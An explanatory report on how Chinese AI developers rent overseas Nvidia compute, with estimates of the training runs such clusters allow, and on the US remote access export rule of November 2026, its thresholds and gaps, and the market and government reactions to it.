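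Many capable models took much less compute to train. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a run of that size would need less than six times INF Tech's number of chips to finish in 100 days. Chinese developers have used even less. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) had 32 billion active weights and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

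A similar estimate for Kimi K3 requires guessing how many tokens it was trained on. Its pretraining would have taken about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with the same number of tokens as K2, or about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> with three times as many. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times K2's total, to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

| Training run | Total FLOP | Time on 2,300 chips at 40% | Time on 15,000 chips at 40% |
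|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, pretraining | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 17 days | 3 days |
| Kimi K3, pretraining (rough estimate) | 1–3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 to 6 months | 1 to 4 weeks |
| A run at 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 18 months | 3 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7.7 years | 14 months |

K3 scored 57.1 on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, while the top model, Claude Fable 5, scored 59.9, codepointer reports. Days before K3's release, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder. If the estimate for K3 is roughly right, a cluster like INF Tech's could have pretrained a model that nearly matched the frontier.

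Published chip-hours provide a second check that doesn't require guessing the number of tokens. DeepSeek disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. At the same utilisation, 2,300 Blackwell chips could do the same work in about 22 days. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese laboratories understate their compute and multiplies DeepSeek's figure by 1.5, which would raise the estimate to 33 days.

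But a developer needs far more compute than its final run uses, because it also has to test designs, run small versions and throw away failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases its conclusion on the finances of OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Reinforcement learning adds to the compute needed, and Moonshot used 51 million small virtual machines for that stage of K3's training. A company with only 2,300 chips could therefore finish one serious model if it already knew what to build, but it would struggle to keep up with frontier developers.

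Even one finished model may matter for a frontier AI licence. INF Tech's cluster could, in eight weeks, pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold that Anthropic recommends. The cluster is about seven times the size at which the new American rule begins to apply.

### Practical limits of training on someone else's machines

Latency, the delay in sending signals over a network, is probably not a barrier to training a large model on a single foreign cluster, because the constant exchanges between chips stay inside the data centre. It would matter if a developer tried to combine several distant clusters into one. ChinaTalk suggests that latency probably prevents Chinese companies from using foreign compute for large training runs, but a reader replied that it should not be a barrier and that rules against exporting Chinese users' data probably matter more.

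Getting enough chips at the right time is harder. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists small allocations, queues and limited freedom to customise the system among the likely problems. A large American developer can tune its software to its hardware and reserve a huge cluster for a long run, while a tenant on shared machines may have to accept the provider's setup and split its work into smaller jobs. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that renting Blackwell chips had been costly and awkward. A dedicated cluster avoids many of these problems, but few providers have 15,000 chips to spare.

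In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia made it harder for Chinese companies to rent large numbers of chips abroad. Its partners faced a quota requiring 51% of their rentals to go to non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). If the quota applied to the number of chips, a provider would need more than 30,000 to rent 15,000 to Chinese companies.

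At 40% utilisation, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 31 million Blackwell chip-hours. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a market price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 in November, at which the run would cost about $220 million. At roughly $3 an hour, the illustrative rate for Tencent's deal, it would cost a little over $90 million. At Beam's utilisation, either figure would more than double.

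Contract length can matter more than the hourly price. At $3 per chip-hour, renting 2,300 chips for 56 days would cost about $9 million, but reserving them for five years would cost about $300 million. A start-up that wants to train only one model therefore has to find a provider willing to rent for a few months, or have enough other work to fill the remaining years.

Many Chinese developers have small budgets by American standards. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

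Renting also exposes trade secrets, because the provider could in principle examine the training code, data and unfinished weights. Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, though they technically could. Chinese customers of American providers face an added risk, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information from those providers about foreigners abroad. Moonshot publishes its finished weights, so their theft would matter less to it than theft of its training methods.

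A large training run abroad is still possible under these limits, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly worked within them. The limits favour companies that can pay for a dedicated cluster years in advance.

### How much Chinese developers depend on foreign compute

Nobody publishes a count of the foreign chips that Chinese companies use, so researchers estimate compute in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. In the first of its two articles, ChinaTalk tried to add up all the compute available to Chinese companies and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

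| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

Remote access is the largest item, at a little over a third of the total, and ChinaTalk calls it the most uncertain. The estimate starts from reported clusters, the most important of which is in Johor, Malaysia, and involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. It assigns a range to each cluster, then applies a multiplier to account for unreported ones. A computer draws values from those ranges many times and takes the middle result. The multiplier is largely a judgement, so the total could be far from the true figure even though it looks precise.

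King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, used a different method and estimated a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The upper end is a ceiling based on King's estimate of all the compute available to rent worldwide, excluding the chips that American laboratories use, and no reporting comes close to it. The lower end comes from known deals, including some capacity that Chinese companies had not yet started using, and King thinks the true number is probably near it. Even that amount would add over 60% to China's own compute, which again makes the rented share a little over a third of the total.

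Both estimates rely on much of the same press reporting, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Smuggling is another source of error. Epoch AI puts smuggled compute at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, well above ChinaTalk's figure. Using Epoch's figure would lower the rented share to about a third, a small change compared with the uncertainty about rentals.

ChinaTalk's second article worked from demand, estimating how much compute Chinese companies needed to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. This is weak confirmation because the result depends heavily on the assumption that only 20% of all the chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both articles could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

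The demand estimate puts the chips needed for all Chinese training at only about 128,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of the estimated remote total. Tencent's Japanese cluster would equal about a quarter of those 128,000. If these figures are roughly right, most of the foreign compute must be used for other purposes, chiefly inference (running finished models for users). This is consistent with Moonshot's inquiries to European data centres, which were mainly about capacity for inference but also covered training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

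Even if training uses only a small share of the foreign chips, a developer can still depend heavily on them for it. Training needs the best hardware, as ChinaTalk points out, and Chinese companies cannot legally buy Blackwell chips. Foreign capacity is also larger relative to the resources of a single Chinese laboratory than to those of its American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than the roughly one million that ChinaTalk thinks all Chinese companies together were using abroad.

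The most direct evidence about a single developer concerns Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases. Unnamed people familiar with its plans told The Business Times that the company expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all foreign compute. If compute alone determined the time between releases, a doubling would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its compute from abroad. Releases also depend on staff, data and failed experiments, so the true share could be higher or lower. The forecast also assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the American rule requires licences and does not cover some smaller rentals.

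Moonshot's need for such chips is probably growing. The company was looking for more access to Blackwell chips to build its next model, Kimi K4, which would be much larger than K3, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

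## Why was this renting legal, and what did the United States change in November 2026?

American export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology. A Chinese company that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia received none of these, so until November 2026 its provider usually needed no licence to serve it. The remote access rule now requires anyone who ships or transfers the chips to get a licence if they know the chips will supply a large amount of compute to a Chinese company. The rental itself still does not count as an export.

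### Why a rental was not an export

The Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules on products with both civilian and military uses. They cover physical goods, software and technology, which here means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. A company may need a licence to export one of these from the United States, reexport it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country.

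An ordinary rental involves none of these movements. The servers stay in place, the program and data belong to the tenant, and the provider hands over only a login, which is not a controlled product.

BIS concluded in a formal opinion in January 2009 that the regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through a cloud or a grid (a pool of linked computers), and it confirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated remote use of software similarly. A company could host a program on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

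This approach works badly for AI chips because they are just as useful from a distance. Lennart Heim, co-author of *Governing Through the Cloud*, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that anyone can use a computer remotely, unlike a missile, which has to be in its user's hands.

Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence to supply chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026). This restricted ownership, but a Chinese company could still rent a cluster that it could not freely buy.

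### Earlier attempts to control remote use

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt with remote use indirectly. The rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, set controls on chips and on the weights of advanced closed models, and expanded a scheme for approving data centres in advance. It would have required licences for chips in most of the world, so BIS could have vetted a data centre before its chips arrived.

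The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to ration chips by total processing performance (TPP), with allocations for each country and for approved companies. In its published answers on the scheme, BIS acknowledged that one company might own the building, another might own the servers, and a third might have access to the compute. The owner of the servers was to apply for approval.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. At the same time, it issued guidance warning that older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could still apply to some rentals. A supplier might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve one of those purposes. Americans who supported such training could also break the law. But the guidance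 created little legal risk for a supplier that knew only that a Chinese company was training a chatbot.

In January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications for exports of certain chips to China case by case, on condition that recipients screened their remote users. It was especially concerned about users on American blacklists or with ties to foreign militaries, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). These conditions applied only to chips that needed such a licence, so they did not affect clusters already running in Malaysia or Japan.

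Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to a product as well as its export, reexport or transfer. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access, China's overseas compute plans*, reported that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. A bill also needs the Senate's approval and normally the president's signature to become law, so the House vote alone did not change the controls, despite the article's headline.

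The November rule still ties its licence requirements to a shipment or transfer of chips. BIS would have had less need to do this if the bill had become law, so the bill was probably still pending then. Its status in the Senate in early December is unclear.

### How BIS issued the new rule

The remote access rule is 132 pages long and took effect without the usual public comment period. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip it, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can then revise the rule.

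The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the BIS press release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This doesn't affect what the rule requires, but it may matter when companies ask BIS to explain wording that other officials chose.

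The text uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology. This wording does not limit the rule to superintelligent systems.

### When a supplier needs a licence

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, or computers containing them, knowing they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to certain companies. The duty to get a licence falls on the party moving the chips, and in some cases on the data centre's owner or operator, but not on the tenant.

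Under export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by never asking who will use a new data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership.

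A customer counts under the new control if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including Iran, North Korea and China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese wherever it rents, although Johnson describes the rule as covering data centres located in the embargoed countries.

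The rule also covers indirect access and compute supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so a provider cannot avoid it by renting to a Singaporean reseller that it knows is serving Alibaba. Minority shareholdings are harder to judge, because a Singaporean company may have no Chinese parent even if several Chinese investors have a lot of influence over it.

American export law sometimes exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here, so a server maker in Taiwan cannot take a covered chip out of the rule's scope by building it into a foreign machine.

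### How much compute counts as significant

A licence is required when the relevant customers have access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. For the newer Blackwell B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, 334 chips would exceed the limit, as would five of Nvidia's standard racks.

How much training can a developer do just below the threshold? Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, operations a second at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the cluster does 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> useful operations a second:

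10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 386 days

The answer is the same for H100s and B200s, because TPP accounts for their different speeds. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take more than ten years.

The threshold therefore rules out frontier-scale training on a single unlicensed cluster, but still allows much useful work. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just under the limit could repeat the pretraining of Kimi K2 in about four months. Matching the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 would take about five months. Fine-tuning a model the size of Kimi K3 on 100 billion tokens would take two or three days.

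Multiplying the number of chips in each reported rental by the TPP of each chip gives a total to compare with the threshold. The engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia rented about 2,400 chips of an unknown type, so the table gives two possibilities.

| Rental | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Malaysia, if the chips were A100s | 12 million | About 1 |
| Engineers in Malaysia, if the chips were H100s | 38 million | 3.2 |
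| INF Tech in Indonesia, 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent in Japan, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

INF Tech's and Tencent's rentals are clearly large enough to fall under the rule. The engineers' rental could have been above or below the threshold, because 2,400 A100s come to 11.98 million TPP and the reported number of servers was approximate.

BIS wanted to limit the compute available for both training and running advanced models, so the threshold also covers clusters that only run finished models. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese companies use most of their foreign chips for inference, the rule may affect inference more than training.

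### Linked data centres

A provider could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings, but the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three unconnected sites with 300 H100s each for the same Chinese customer would each be well below the threshold, but if they were networked in this way, they would have a combined TPP of about 14.2 million and need a licence.

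This makes splitting unattractive for a large training run, because connecting the sites makes them more useful for training but also more likely to count as one data centre.

Large cloud companies face a different problem because they often connect sites for ordinary commercial reasons, such as keeping a service running when one building loses power. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether their Chinese customers' compute might count together, and whether to separate it from other customers' compute. The firm also recommends commenting on the threshold and the method for adding compute together, which suggests that companies may find both hard to apply.

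It is less clear what happens when a tenant rents from two unrelated providers and connects their clusters itself. The providers may not know about each other, so they might not know that their combined capacity exceeds the limit.

### When a data centre changes customers

A data centre may take on its first Chinese customer two years after buying its chips. BIS can still require a licence, because export law treats a change in a product's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the product.

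The owner or operator must therefore get a licence before it starts providing significant compute to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even if they took no part in the original purchase.

This provision of the rule comes closest to regulating the rental itself. It also applies American law to foreign companies' decisions about foreign customers, even when the machines left the United States years earlier or were never there.

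### The exception for recommender systems

BIS does not require a licence for what it calls "commercial recommender systems", which select the products an online shop displays or the videos that appear in a social media feed. It considers them less of a threat to national security than other uses of advanced chips.

The exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommendation services and also develop language models. But the same chips can do both jobs. A provider may know the size of a customer's cluster from billing records, but it needs information about the work itself to check whether the customer uses the cluster only for recommendations.

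### What happens to an application

BIS will decide applications case by case. It has been stricter with Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register kept a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, so BIS would normally refuse them.

Under those policies, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting approval to rent a Malaysian cluster than to buy it. This makes some sense, because a non-Chinese provider keeps control of the machines and can cut off the customer, whereas a Chinese owner could move them. The January rule had produced a less logical result. BIS would consider exports of some chips to a data centre in Beijing case by case, but presume against sending them to the same company's site in Malaysia.

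Reviewing licence applications "case by case" gives BIS a lot of discretion. BIS could approve most rentals on condition that providers monitor them, or refuse nearly all.

### Existing rentals and the 90-day period

Data centres that were providing significant compute to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A provider that applies in good time may still miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

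Data centres that continue existing services without a licence will "face future export restrictions", meaning that BIS threatens to restrict what they can buy later. This penalty is odd because, for new shipments, the rule requires a licence and supplying the chips without one is a breach.

The likely reason is that an existing rental may involve no new export or transfer. The chips are already in place, and neither their use nor their user is changing, so no obvious event requires a licence. BIS can still deny the provider the next generation of chips, but this threat is weaker for a company that built a single cluster for a single Chinese tenant than for one planning to expand, for which it is serious.

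A separate 30-day provision covers some shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

### Five countries with their own licence requirement

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. This requirement concerns smuggling more than renting. It applies whoever the data centre's customers are, so a Malaysian university buying chips for its own research could need a licence.

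The exemption for American-headquartered companies applies only if the exporter or other supplier meets certain reporting requirements. If those are met, an American cloud company can keep expanding in Johor without a licence for each delivery, while a Malaysian competitor there must apply for licences.

The exemption does not cover the separate requirement on remote access. If the American company plans to rent the chips to ByteDance, and the cluster is above the threshold, the supplier still needs a licence. Suppose that an exporter ships 1,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of 15.8 million, and that one tenant will use them all to develop language models:

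| Owner and location of the data centre | Tenant | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of remote access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Chinese | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | American | No, if the supplier reports it | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese | No, if the supplier reports it | Yes |
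| Japanese company in Japan | Japanese | No | No |
| Japanese company in Japan | Chinese | No | Yes |

Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. It has also threatened import restrictions, tighter licensing and other measures against governments that tolerate evasion. These powers could discourage providers from moving their business to a sixth country.

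### What the rule leaves open

Chinese companies can still rent small clusters without a licence in most countries. It is not entirely clear whether the threshold applies to each company separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If each company has its own allowance, one large data centre could serve ten Chinese customers with 700 H100s each, but if their capacity counts together, the second customer would put the data centre over the limit.

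Chips outside American jurisdiction are also unaffected, but there may not be many advanced ones. American export law covers many chips made abroad with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule keeps this provision's worldwide scope. A Chinese company could rent a Chinese manufacturer's chips in a foreign data centre, but this might still put the provider at risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of US export controls. Smuggled Nvidia chips remain subject to the rule, but their owners are unlikely to apply for a licence.

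The licence requirement also omits data centres inside the United States, which is stranger. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a sale from Nvidia in California to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. BIS's own wording is less clear, because its summary refers to "overseas data centers" while its longer explanation refers to data centres "wherever located".

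A Chinese company can therefore probably still rent a large cluster in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this rule, though the same rental in Malaysia would require one. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights might have limited which weights the company could take back to China, but BIS has now rescinded it. Other laws could still apply, including the controls on military intelligence and weapons. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap because it would let Commerce regulate remote access to a chip even if the chip stays where it is.

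The rule also does not restrict developers from most other countries. A British or American company can rent as many chips in Japan as it can afford, because the restriction applies only to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. In Malaysia, an American company operating its own data centre has an advantage over local firms. The rule would not help the United States enforce a frontier AI licence against its own developers.

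### The dispute over earlier deployments

Lawyers and officials disagree about how clearly the law allowed these rentals before November. Wiley takes the simplest view, concluding from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that export controls did not stop data centres from providing remote access to countries that could not receive the chips themselves. It reads the new rule as narrowing that position without fully reversing it.

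John Moolenaar, who chairs the U.S. House committee on strategic competition with China, said the rule closes "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). A loophole is normally something the law permits, although politicians use the word loosely.

The rule itself is less lenient. It includes statements about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". The disagreement is probably about the 2023 licence requirement for supplying chips to Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS now describes that requirement as covering chips exported "for" such companies, which could include more than the chips they buy.

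Megaspeed's dealings with Alibaba raise the same question of who the real buyer was. A provider that orders chips for a single Chinese tenant can argue that it sells only computing time, which BIS said in 2009 the regulations did not cover. BIS could reply that the chips were meant for the tenant from the start, especially if the tenant chose the hardware or paid for it in advance.

Other parts of the rule support the provider. BIS calls the remote access requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the earlier controls did not already cover every large rental. BIS also invites existing providers to apply for a licence and continue operating, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed they had been breaking the law.

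On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended. It also said that, until further notice, "bona fide" data centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of this guidance. This applied only to operators whose activities were consistent with the regulations, so it didn't help a provider whose compliance was in doubt.

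The answer also affects what companies can legally do with the chips after delivery. Under American export law, a company can commit an offence by using, servicing or reselling a product it knows was exported illegally. If a supplier needed a licence for the original delivery and never got one, the chips remain a legal risk for everyone who handles them, including a new owner. Wise and colleagues advise companies that may have broken the 2023 requirement to consider reporting themselves.

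The case for legality is strongest when an independent provider bought chips for its general business and rented some to a Chinese customer, because the 2009 opinion appears to cover exactly that situation. The case is weaker when a cluster was built to order for one Chinese company. Many of the largest reported deals are closer to this second kind, and a court case or formal enforcement decision would probably be needed to settle whether BIS can treat them as unlicensed exports.

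## What has the restriction achieved so far, and what does it cost?

In its first two weeks, the remote access rule made it much harder to build new Nvidia clusters for Chinese customers in Southeast Asia. Nobody has shown how much compute Chinese developers have lost. They may have lost very little so far, because data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Asian cloud providers have borne most of the early burden, partly because chip sellers have gone further than the rule requires.

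### The rush before the rule

Chinese companies were looking for more foreign capacity before the Commerce Department announced the rule on 16 November. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story dated 12 November, reports that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to secure Nvidia chips overseas. Other companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving chips, and smaller laboratories were considering it. Reuters relied on three unnamed people and gave no number of chips or contracts, so the "rush" in the headline may have been mostly inquiries.

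The companies feared a different measure, the Remote Access Security Act. The House had passed it by 369 votes to 22, and the companies thought the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive could help it pass the Senate.

Reserving chips early gave customers little protection, because a supplier now generally needs a licence to ship chips for a large Chinese cluster even if the customer signed before the rule. The rush also makes the later figures harder to interpret, because if Chinese companies hurried to reserve chips in early November, demand would probably have dipped later that month anyway.

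### What happened to the market

On 26 November CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would not supply them if any of the capacity was rented to Chinese firms. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, and Nvidia did not immediately respond (Stan 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). It is unclear how many sellers took this position.

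This condition is much stricter than the rule, which allows a Chinese customer about 750 H100s without a licence, and stricter than Nvidia's own cap of about half. Sellers have good reason to be cautious, because misjudging a neocloud's customers could break American law and the rule is unclear about how to add up several Chinese customers' compute. Refusing them all is simpler, but it cuts off small rentals that BIS chose not to restrict.

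Nvidia asked the manufacturers it works with to stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, which Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Some of this disruption therefore affects Malaysian or Singaporean businesses with no Chinese tenants.

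Some operators are trying to sell their chips or find other tenants. Thousands of B300 chips, a recent Blackwell model, have gone up for sale since the rule took effect. Many were meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. Ronit Jain, chief executive of the New York start-up Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that neoclouds in the region had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". Jain would not name any buyers or sellers.

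Liquid Compute also publishes a price index. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that a B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7%. This is weak evidence of the rule's effect for several reasons:

- The comparison starts almost three weeks before the rule took effect, so some of the fall may have come earlier.
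- The price was still 58% higher than a year before, when it was $4.55.
- New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources cited by the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, which suggests that buyers still want more chips than Nvidia can deliver.
- Liquid Compute is building an exchange for computing capacity, so it has a commercial interest in stories about spare chips looking for buyers.

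The largest figure is $12.58 billion, SemiAnalysis's count of the AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) repeats the number without explaining how the research firm obtained it. SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip supply chain and says it has many private sources. It may have built the figure from individual contracts, but outsiders cannot check them.

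If all $12.58 billion were for three-year rentals of Blackwell chips, it would pay for roughly 67,000 chips at $7.19 an hour, or 160,000 at the $3 an hour used earlier to illustrate Tencent's deal. Those chips would equal roughly 170,000 to 400,000 H100s, or about a sixth to two-fifths of the foreign compute that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies were using. But much of the delayed business probably concerns clusters that were not yet running, so subtracting it from the compute those companies have now would be a mistake.

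The total also combines delays with cancellations, which have very different consequences. A provider that gets a licence in January may lose only a few weeks' revenue, and one that finds an American tenant may lose almost nothing. The total does not separate training from inference or show how much of the business was Chinese.

Smugglers have a strong incentive to move unwanted chips from Southeast Asia to Shenzhen, where prices are very high, and the rule may have strengthened it by leaving operators with chips to sell. Stan reports that a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the Shenzhen grey market, enough to rent an eight-chip server abroad for nearly seven years at $7.19 per chip-hour. It is hard to tell how much the rule has added to that price without an earlier one for comparison. Two of Reuters's sources said traders had started stockpiling restricted chips before the rule because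 buyers expected a crackdown on smuggling.

None of this evidence measures training directly, and no public report has identified a Chinese training run that stopped because of the rule. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to shift towards training at home and running finished models abroad. This would reverse the pattern the Financial Times described in 2025. One plausible reason is that a company can divide inference among small, unconnected clusters below the licence threshold, whereas a large training run needs its chips linked together.

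### How Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia responded

Nvidia servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law in June 2025, but later that year, under American pressure, the government began to require a permit for moving high-performance American AI chips out of the country. The permit helps against smuggling but does little about rentals, because rented chips stay in Malaysia.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. People planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, location and how many AI chips they were bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Johari wanted restricted chips to be for domestic use rather than re-export. A chip in Johor that a company in Beijing uses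 remotely could easily meet that description, since nobody has re-exported it.

Johari also said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, because he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own data centres. Within a week, Reuters reported that Malaysia was investigating it, although it is unclear what changed.

After Washington announced the rule, Johari told Malaysian data centres to comply with it. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), the government would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the requirements from Washington. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose from a dispute over chips or from tenants leaving. MN Holdings, a Malaysian data-centre stock, fell by as much as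 19.35% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). That was one company's low point on one day, and it reflects investors' fears more than lost business.

Malaysian officials were unsure what the rule required and asked Washington to clarify it, particularly on licences and on providing data-centre services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The second question matters more for rentals. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that by 24 November, after the United States blacklisted companies in Malaysia, the Malaysian government was preparing an advisory for data-centre operators. An advisory about blacklisted companies would still leave most Chinese firms free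 to rent under Malaysian law.

Singapore's first response concerned its reputation. On 16 November the government said in a statement that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day two ministries said they were studying the measure (AsiaOne, 2026, *US chip export control*). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, sought "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

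Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then made a more concrete offer to help the United States check how companies use AI chips in Singapore. He also said Singapore would act firmly against companies that used the country to get around export controls. Helping with checks would let Singapore cooperate without enforcing American export controls itself.

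Indonesia, where INF Tech reportedly rented its cluster, seems to have made no prominent public response by early December. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore has announced its own rule on which foreign companies may rent advanced chips, and for now both governments mostly rely on American law.

### China's threat of countermeasures

China objected on 17 November, before the rule took effect. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, the use of American law to control conduct in other countries (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion': Chinese foreign ministry*).

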